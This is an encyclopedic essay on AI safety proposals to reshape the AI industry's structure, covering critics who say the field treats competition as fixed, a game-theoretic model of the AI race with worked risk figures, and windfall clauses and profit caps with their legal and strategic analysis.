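# AI safety proposals to change the structure of the AI industry

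## The charge that AI safety takes competition for granted

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy whose members try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Most of their work is technical. They test models, study how they work inside and look for training methods that make them behave as intended. A smaller body of work deals with the organizations, mostly companies, that train frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. People in the field call these organizations laboratories. Several laboratories want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which would far outperform people at nearly all of it. They compete for customers, engineers, chips and capital. "Race dynamics" is the usual name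 for the pressure this puts on each developer to give up safety for speed because a rival may get there first.

Some people in AI safety have proposed changing the competition itself. They would license developers, limit the computing power that anyone may use, put development under public or joint ownership, or have companies share or cap their profits. These measures affect market structure: how many firms compete, who owns them, how hard it is for new ones to enter, and what the winner gains.

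Critics from outside AI safety say that people in the field treat competition as a fixed condition, when it results from laws and choices that could be changed.

### What the critics wrote

The bluntest statement of the charge is the title of a 2023 blog post by the sociologist Mark Carrigan, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, which asks why people who fear AGI will not discuss capitalism. The post describes a podcast interview with the physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Asked why companies were racing toward something that might destroy everyone, Tegmark blamed Moloch rather than economics. Moloch is an ancient god whose name people in AI safety use for competition that drives everybody to a result nobody wants. Tegmark said that we see the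 trick, but "we still have no choice but to fall for it". Carrigan found this incredibly weird. Tegmark seemed to use Moloch sometimes as a synonym for capitalist competition and sometimes as a real force that replaced the motives of the people involved.

The post is only a few paragraphs long and rests on that one interview. Carrigan ends by asking whether anyone has seen other examples, so the title is a hypothesis about a field based on evidence about one man. Tegmark is also an awkward example, because he talked as if stopping were impossible while campaigning for everyone to do it.

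In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (New York Times, 2023), Evgeny Morozov criticized an ideology he called "A.G.I.-ism", whose adherents believe that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, will be good for everyone. He traced it to neoliberalism, the program of privatization, deregulation and free trade that Margaret Thatcher defended by saying there was no alternative, and he argued that the two share three biases. The market bias is the belief that private firms outperform public bodies. His example was Uber, which courted cities with cheap rides, then raised prices when its investors demanded returns. The adaptation bias is the preference for adjusting to the world over changing it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, worried about how quickly institutions could adapt to AI, and Morozov asked why they should only adapt. The efficiency bias puts measurable output above civic purposes,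 which he thought would harm universities, hospitals and newspapers.

Most of Morozov's argument has little to do with AI safety. His main target is Altman and what he calls the A.G.I. lobby, the people who want the technology built. He accuses people of taking for granted that AGI will arrive and that private companies will deliver it, but he barely mentions the race between those companies. Safety advocates appear at the start, where he cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk that more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed. Near the end, he dismisses a proposed "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" as "premised on the false idea that there's no alternative to A.G.I." This suggests that a public program would not satisfy him if AGI remained its premise. He would rather governments spent the money on culture and education.

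The economist Dean Baker thought Morozov had made a version of the same mistake. In *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, Baker objected to the choice between "the market" and "the government". He wrote that governments always set the rules within which private firms operate, and that those rules are "infinitely malleable"; his first example was patents and copyrights. This is probably the clearest explanation of why it is wrong to treat competition as natural, since a market is already a set of legal decisions. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* made a related point about the race to AGI. It argued that under both Biden and Trump, the US government acted as the race's "chief enabler", using investment, executive power and a refusal to regulate to push American firms ahead.

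An older line of criticism comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), Chiang discussed Elon Musk's story of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ruins the world to get more of them, which he thought described a company. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said more generally that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". Klein later took this remark as his starting point in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (2023).

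Chiang makes a psychological claim about where rich founders get their picture of a dangerous machine, which does not establish whether the picture is wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) raised roughly this objection, arguing that a fusion plant's resemblance to a star is no reason to think nobody will build one. Chiang's claim also does not address the explanations that safety researchers give for the race between laboratories. Later critics adopted his suspicion but had to find their own evidence.

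The most systematic evidence comes from *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), which examines one text from each of three camps and considers, among other things, whether it presents AI development as inevitable. For people who fear extinction from AI, it uses *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. For enthusiasts, it uses the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, and for critics focused on AI's present-day harms, the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Oldenburg and Papyshev judge MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", with an arms race carrying humanity toward a point of no return.

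But Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three camps. Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity, and DAIR's researchers expect AI to entrench inequality unless people take power away from those who now hold it. The measure is also questionable, because it classes a text as deterministic if its writers predict disaster *unless* somebody acts, and almost any warning does that. MIRI's staff ask for an international "off switch" for AI development, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the race couldn't be stopped. The study also covers only one text per camp, which is thin evidence about a whole field, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present it as a snapshot.

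### Three versions of the charge

Put side by side, these writers are making different accusations, and a person could be guilty of one and innocent of the others.

One version of the charge is that people in AI safety misdiagnose why laboratories race. Critics say their explanations appeal to Moloch, game theory or evolution, and leave out the investors, corporate law and governments that made the race possible. Carrigan makes this kind of complaint. Checking the charge requires reading the explanations.

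A separate accusation is that even if the field got all the better tests, better training methods and published safety policies it asked for, the same firms, with the same owners, could still be racing for the same prize. Morozov's adaptation bias comes closest to this version. The evidence on this charge about remedies is what people in AI safety have actually proposed and how much effort they have put behind each proposal. A proposal that a few people wrote up once and nobody pursued should not count for much.

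The conduct charge is that people who believe AGI is coming regardless may decide that careful people should build it first, and may then found, join or invest in a laboratory. A new laboratory adds a competitor and may give the existing ones another reason to hurry, so that believing competition is unstoppable helps to make it true. Published arguments matter less for this charge than the record of who founded which laboratories, with whose money, and how they behaved once they had rivals.

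Tegmark's case shows why it helps to consider the charges separately. His talk of Moloch supports the diagnosis charge, but his campaign for a pause is evidence against the remedy charge. Neither fact establishes anything about people who went to work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A safety text that invites the charge

The chapter on the "AI race" in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a general audience, would be a good choice for a critic who wanted a single document from inside the field. Its three authors all worked at the Center for AI Safety, which hosted the extinction statement.

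"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that competition can push even companies that want to be careful into neglecting safety, because a firm that follows rigorous safety procedures moves more slowly than one that does not and may lose customers to it. The paper cites precedents from other industries. In the 1960s Ford was losing sales to imports and planned to design and build a new car in 25 months. The result was the Pinto, whose gas tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Boeing hurried out an updated airliner to keep up with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes of that plane.

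The stakes are higher for states. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine military leaders who see a 10 percent chance that an AI program will cause a catastrophe, but a 99 percent chance of losing a war without it. Leaders who think they would lose everything in a defeat may accept the 10 percent risk. If every side reasons this way, the world faces a risk that nobody wanted.

The argument then turns to evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI models seem to meet these conditions. They differ from one another, developers build each generation on the most successful models of the last, rivals copy what works, and some models spread much further than others. On this view, selection determines which models spread, and developers' intentions matter little. The paper's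 example is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no need to make a financial return. In 2019, short of capital compared with richer rivals, it adopted a structure that allowed investors a capped profit. Safety-minded employees later left and formed Anthropic, which came to accept the "necessity of commercialization" and now adds to the competitive pressure. The paper grants that many people at both companies sincerely care about safety, but argues that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

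The sentence fits the diagnosis charge very well because it doesn't mention investors, legislators or courts. The history just before it describes people who left a laboratory over safety and ended up with a competing one, which is the standard example for the conduct charge.

Yet just before turning to evolution, Hendrycks and his co-authors write that if AI does bring about an existential catastrophe, the likeliest reason will be that people did not work together to end the races, which implies that somebody could end them. The end of the chapter calls for safety rules that bind every developer and for international agreements with verification. It also says that "direct public control of general-purpose AI systems may eventually be necessary", and suggests that nations might collaborate on a single effort, as they do in particle physics at CERN. This goes well beyond leaving competition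 alone, but it takes up only one paragraph, which doesn't cover who would pay for the project, who would govern it or what would happen to the existing companies.

### The industry in late 2026

The competition involves few firms. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind. Which firm leads depends partly on the test, and the lead does not last. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another, often within months.

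AI laboratories differ in who owns them and how they are funded. Google and Meta pay for their models out of large existing businesses, while OpenAI took billions from Microsoft. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Because it does little besides build and sell AI models, its filings show unusually clearly what it costs to run a laboratory.

Revenue has grown very fast. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reported. More than half of that went on computing and infrastructure, which cost $8.95 billion according to International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. The later figures come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Third-quarter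 revenue was $16.96 billion. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. (Its reported net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, and says little about the business.)

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. That is about thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the $69.8 billion due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. A company with these commitments needs to keep growing whether or not any rival is close behind.

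Anthropic could slow down for a while. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion more. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Ordinary shareholders supply most of the money but could not easily make him break that promise, because the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. However, the company would still have to pay its suppliers and landlords while it slowed down.

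The rivals also have financial ties to one another. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents it computing power, under an arrangement worth up to $114.5 billion through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which also lists a computing contract with SpaceXAI. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), a collection of press comment on the filing, includes a reporter's remark that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on customers who are also competitors. When Anthropic wins a customer from Google, Google loses a sale but gains as a shareholder and a supplier. The industry therefore only loosely resembles a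 race between separate companies in which each loses whatever another wins.

### What a proposal can alter

Those arrangements rest on contracts, corporate charters and law, which a government or the companies could in principle rewrite. A proposal might change any of six things.

- The prize, or what the winner stands to gain. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employee stock options and restricted shares, and buyers paid it in the hope of very large future profits. A company could promise in advance to give away a set share of extreme profits, or limit what any investor may receive.
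- The owner. A government could buy shares or take laboratories over, and several states could found a laboratory together.
- Entry, meaning how hard it is for a new developer to start. The cost of chips already keeps nearly everyone out. A license requirement would raise the barrier further, while publicly funded computing power would lower it.
- Scale. Lawmakers could set a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, or on the chips that one site may hold.
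- Pace, or how soon each model follows the last. Laboratories might agree to slow down together, which no single one of them may dare to do alone.
- The number of firms. Governments can block mergers, break companies up or require them to open their systems to others. They can also go the other way and push the laboratories into one.

Changing one of these conditions usually changes others. A licensing rule meant to control entry will tend to fix the number of firms as well. A cap on profits makes data centers harder to finance, which may slow the pace of development or may only send investors to a competitor without a cap. How much any of these changes would improve safety depends on how strongly each condition affects a developer's choice between care and speed, and estimating that effect requires a model of the race. Some of the danger would remain even without a race. Hendrycks and colleagues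 point out that Chernobyl was a state-run project free of international competition, yet a badly prepared night shift blew up the reactor.

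## A model of the race and what a proposal can change in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, models the race as a game simple enough to solve by hand. Researchers are still building on it. The game leaves out nearly everything about real laboratories, including their investors, but it is useful for comparing proposals because the risk of disaster in it depends only on three numbers and on what the teams know about each other.

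### The game

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner then runs its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster that ruins everybody with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

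The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins with an AI that works
- 1 − e for a team that loses to a rival whose AI works
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much worse it is for a team to see a rival succeed than to succeed itself. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company's enmity would presumably come mostly from losing customers and profits to the rival, rather than from hatred. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it should have a lower e toward Anthropic than a company that owns no shares in it.

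The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, capabilities usually differ by several points, so a team that abandons all its precautions will rarely overtake a more capable one. If μ is 0.1, the team that takes the bigger risk usually wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They began with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when people knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard the problem was.

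Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, since either outcome pays only if the winner's AI works. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the chance that this team is the winner, 1/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

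s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

### Two teams, and then one change at a time

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team can gain by changing its safety level. If one team lowers its level from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But the risk of disaster also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases where that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005.

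If each team knows its own capability, a team with capability x chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2, so stronger teams are more careful. The winner's capability averages two-thirds and its safety averages one-third, so the risk rises to 67 percent.

If every team's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team matters, and the leader's safety level is that margin divided by e. When e is 1 and the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.5. Its rival could match that score only by dropping every precaution, but winning that way would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The risk of disaster is 70 percent in this case and 67 percent on average.

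Other values in the same formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the outcome worse, while less enmity and a larger role for capability make it better. The zeros should not be taken literally. They appear because the game lets any team achieve complete safety by making a fixed sacrifice, an option no real laboratory has.

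Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. At that level of enmity, though, adding teams lowers the risk only once the risk is already down to about 5 percent.

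### Whether information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge raises the risk. In every row of the table, the teams that know nothing are the safest. A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak, or whether a rival is close behind, can't tell when a gamble is worth taking.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous technology, where a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves those odds. It is still at least as safe for states not to know their own capability as to know it. But making everyone's capability public is more dangerous than keeping it private only when decisiveness is high.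 In the case the paper plots, this change happens at a decisiveness of 6, where a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that level, luck matters more and openness is safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

The original game is also played only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other over time and can speed up or pause at any moment. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this version, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Laboratories release one model after another and react to each other's releases, so this version is probably the better guide for designing an agreement to slow down. The earlier result applies more naturally to a single final sprint.

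There is a little evidence on whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more cautious when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. These findings were exploratory,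 and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the race model hurts everyone. The findings suggest that people respond to their rivals, but they don't confirm any particular formula.

### Competitive pressure

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has worked on models of this kind, defines competitive pressure as how much a competitor's probability of winning rises with each extra unit it invests in winning, while its rivals' investment stays fixed. In the original game with ignorant teams, giving up ε of safety raises a team's probability of winning by ε/μ, so the pressure is 1/μ, and doubling μ halves it.

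The slope is flat in a lottery, where effort doesn't help, and for a competitor so far ahead or behind that more effort would change nothing. It can be very steep when rivals are level. According to Dafoe, rising pressure drives some competitors out and leads the rest to put more into winning and less into anything else they value. This can happen even when nobody outside the race is at risk. For example, in an auction where all bidders must pay what they bid, win or lose, people waste money trying to outdo each other.

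One objection to the claim that competition erodes safety is that customers often pay extra for safety, as they do with cars and baby products. Dafoe answers that "safety" in these models means only the part of safety that does not help a developer win. That meets the objection, but it makes the claim close to true by definition. It also leaves open how much of the safety people care about does not help a developer win.

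For ordinary harms, the part that companies neglect may be small. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking damages the agency's reputation or brings a penalty from a regulator. Safety training reduces the resulting costs, and an agency with lower costs can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

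The result is less reassuring about laboratories, which most resemble the supplier in Tsoy's model. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The main version of the model has only one supplier, so it doesn't cover competition between laboratories. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has reason to avoid giving bad advice because its customers can complain afterward, but a catastrophe might leave no customers to complain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a mixed record even for ordinary products, where firms selling close substitutes may compete on safety but reputation protects buyers less well as the number of firms grows.

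### What each proposal would change

The original game has no clock, so it can't represent a proposal to slow everyone down equally. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, added one. In Gan's example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months. The laboratories hurry partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it adds. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent. (Both figures average over the order in which Gan removes the two causes.)

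These percentages would favor proposals that shrink the prize, but they are weak evidence. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other forces do not.

The original game also fits computing power poorly. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing may raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. A compute cap might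 also narrow the gaps between teams, which in the original game would mean a lower μ and more danger.

Other proposals act directly on s, the safety level that each team chooses. A license can set a minimum, and *Both eyes open* (2023) shows, in a related model, that better inspectors reduce what an unsafe company can earn. Laboratories could also agree to stay above the equilibrium level of safety, though each would gain by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if their rivals stop, but poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

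Armstrong and colleagues suggested some of these changes, including building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and forming joint projects, and they thought μ was largely a matter of technology. The suggestions are their own judgment, because the model takes n, e and μ as inputs fixed before the game begins. Solving it doesn't show whether a government or a company could change them. Citing the model as proof that the race is unavoidable therefore treats an assumption as a result. Nor can the model prove that a proposal would work. It can be solved with e halved by a treaty, but that doesn't show whether anyone would sign the treaty.

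The table shows which way each type of proposal would push the original game if it worked as intended. The entry for windfall clauses follows *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which found that a pledge to give away extreme profits acts like a reduction in enmity.

| Proposal | Quantity | Effect in the race model |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause or profit cap | Enmity | Falls if losing costs less, which lowers risk |
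| Public ownership stake or wealth fund | Enmity | Falls if one owner holds shares in several laboratories and influences them; otherwise little changes |
| Single national project | Number of teams, enmity | Fewer teams at home lower risk; more hostility abroad raises it |
| Joint international project | Number of teams, enmity | Both fall, which usually lowers risk |
| Public AI model or public computing power | Number of teams | Rises if new developers enter, which usually raises risk; the model has no place for an unusually cautious entrant |
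| Frontier license | Safety level, number of teams | A legal minimum raises safety; fewer teams usually lower risk |
| Compute cap | μ | Falls if capabilities move closer together, which raises risk; the model leaves out any benefit from extra time |
| Agreement to slow down | Safety level | Rises for as long as the teams comply |
| Merger | Number of teams | Falls, which usually lowers risk |
| Break-up, open access or interoperability | Number of teams | Rises if new rivals appear, which usually raises risk |

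## Windfall clauses and profit caps

A windfall clause is a contract in which a company with modest profits promises to give away a set share of them if they become enormous. A profit cap limits what each investor may earn and sends the excess to a charity or the public. Both reduce how much a company gains by winning the AI race rather than losing it, and a company can adopt either without waiting for a government. Researchers have worked out the windfall clause in some detail, but no laboratory appears to have signed one. OpenAI had the best-known profit cap at a laboratory, which lasted from 2019 to 2025.

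### The windfall function

*Windfall Clause*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) tried to turn that principle into a contract. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and OpenAI was one of their funders.

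O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause because they were worried about how income from AI would be distributed, rather than about accidents. If AI can do nearly all human work, wages may collapse while the income goes to the shareholders of a few firms. Poor countries might also lose the chance to grow by offering cheap labor, as earlier industrializers did. Under the clause, firms would commit in advance to sharing any "windfall", loosely defined as annual pre-tax profits above 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

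A schedule called the windfall function sets how much a firm owes. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offered this version as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
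| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equal 2 percent of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percent. On the next 0.9 percent it would owe 1 percent, or 0.009 percent of gross world product. On the last 1 percent it would owe 20 percent, or 0.2 percent of gross world product. The total is 0.209 percent of gross world product, a little over a tenth of the firm's profits.

Tying the brackets to world output keeps the clause from triggering merely because the whole economy has grown. The 1 percent bracket makes a firm start paying small amounts well before any windfall. These early payments are meant to give the charity receiving them some practice and to make it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant the promise seriously.

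In 2020 Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits were above 0.1 percent of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had reached about 0.06 percent in 2018. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a signatory would start paying at a profit of about $120 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing, but Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI laboratories use, probably earns more than that. If Nvidia signed and made a profit of $200 billion, it would owe only $800 million, which is 1 percent of the $80 billion above the threshold. The 20 percent rate would start at a profit of about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any existing company earns.

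O'Keefe and colleagues aimed the windfall clause at firms that build or use windfall-generating AI, but a firm that supplies the builders, such as Nvidia, may collect much of the money first. A clause that only laboratories signed would not cover the supplier's profits.

### Why directors could sign

The directors of an American corporation must act in its best interests, and promising to give away billions of dollars can look like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrated on the law of Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated. Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over charitable gifts, on the theory that generosity earns goodwill, but they require a gift to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on the federal tax deduction for corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that shareholders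 had challenged corporate philanthropy in court seven times and lost every time.

A firm earning 2 percent of gross world product would give slightly more than a tenth of its profits, and richer firms would give more. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. They compared the promise to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, the year the company was valued at $100 million, and they later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody in 2005 knew the options would be worth so much.

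"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, the paper puts the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. This was around 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015, so a very rich company could afford it.

In return, the firm might improve its reputation with customers, hire researchers who care about ethics more easily, and gain some protection from governments. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a state would hesitate to seize a company that had promised its profits to the world, since other countries would object. One of their precedents is rather discouraging. In 1946 a Belgian mining company, embarrassed by its profits from selling uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Congo a large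 check for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to how much the company had made.

The legal argument weakens as AI improves. If the firm in O'Keefe and colleagues' example had a 10 percent chance of a windfall instead of 1 percent, and the payments would begin in ten years instead of 41, the same formula would give an expected cost of about $170 billion. Directors would find that cost much harder to defend to shareholders and would be less willing to sign. The researchers anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

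"The Windfall Clause" proposed a contract rather than a tax because it judged a tax that shared AI profits around the world to be politically infeasible, though it agreed that taxes set by elected governments are often more legitimate. It also described antitrust law as unlikely to help much, because having a monopoly is legal in the United States if the firm got it by fair means. The proposal accepts that a few firms may dominate the industry and would have them share what they earn, which is close to what Morozov called the adaptation bias.

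### What the clause does to the race

Bova and colleagues noticed that a windfall clause, which is designed for fairness, might also make the race safer. They added two parameters to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues: p, the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d, how bad a firm thinks it is for that money to go to charity, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

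Every firm, winner or loser, gets the same satisfaction from the donated part. They now compete only for the part that the winner keeps. The effect on their choices is the same as if enmity, e, had fallen to

e × (1 − p)/(1 − pd)

In the earlier example with publicly known capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.3. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2), enmity falls from 1 to 0.56 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.54, which cuts the risk of disaster from 70 percent to 46 percent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.49 even though it gives away half its winnings, and the weaker firm's rises from 0 to 0.22. A pledge of about 74 percent would make the leader choose complete safety.

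Bova and colleagues also asked when firms would join before anyone knows who is strongest. If the firms pledge everything, they have no reason to race and there is no disaster, so each gets a certain payoff of 1 − d. A firm joins if this is more than it expects from racing. With two firms, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, a firm that expects capabilities to become public has an expected payoff of one-sixth from racing, so it should accept any clause with d below five-sixths. With five firms, the expected payoff falls to one-thirtieth, and almost any clause would be better. In a milder race between two firms, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 2, each expects 0.58, so d must be below 0.42.

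Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose by giving up the race. Bova and colleagues warn against making a race more dangerous on purpose to get signatures, since the talks might then fail.

This encouraging result depends on a very large pledge. Under the 2020 schedule, the firm earning 2 percent of gross world product gives away about 10 percent of its profits. In the example above, a 10 percent pledge raises the leader's safety level only from 0.3 to 0.33. Even a firm earning 10 percent of gross world product would give away just 18 percent. A clause mild enough for directors to sign would do little for safety, because stopping the race would require them to pledge most of the prize.

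In the model, the clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a firm from benefiting from the safer race while keeping its own profits, but a single refusal cancels the arrangement. A laboratory founded after the signing would raise the same problem.

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger Larks, warns about letting the winning firm's chief executive direct the donations. The model gives this worry some support. It assumes that all firms like the donations equally, but a chief executive who picks the causes will like them much more than the losers do. If the winner values the donations as much as its own profits, and the losers resent them as much as they resent the winner's profits, the gap between winning and losing doesn't shrink.

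### Whether anyone could collect

Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because firms that joined early would usually still prefer it to no clause once they learned who was ahead. This gives firms a reason not to quit during the race, but no reason to pay afterward, when the AI works, the danger has passed, and the winner would be richer if it kept the money. If the winner's rivals expect it to default, the clause will not make them more careful beforehand.

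In a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. That figure is too high for the schedule above, under which such a company would owe about $2.3 trillion if world output were $100 trillion, but even a small fraction of $2.3 trillion would fund a very large legal effort.

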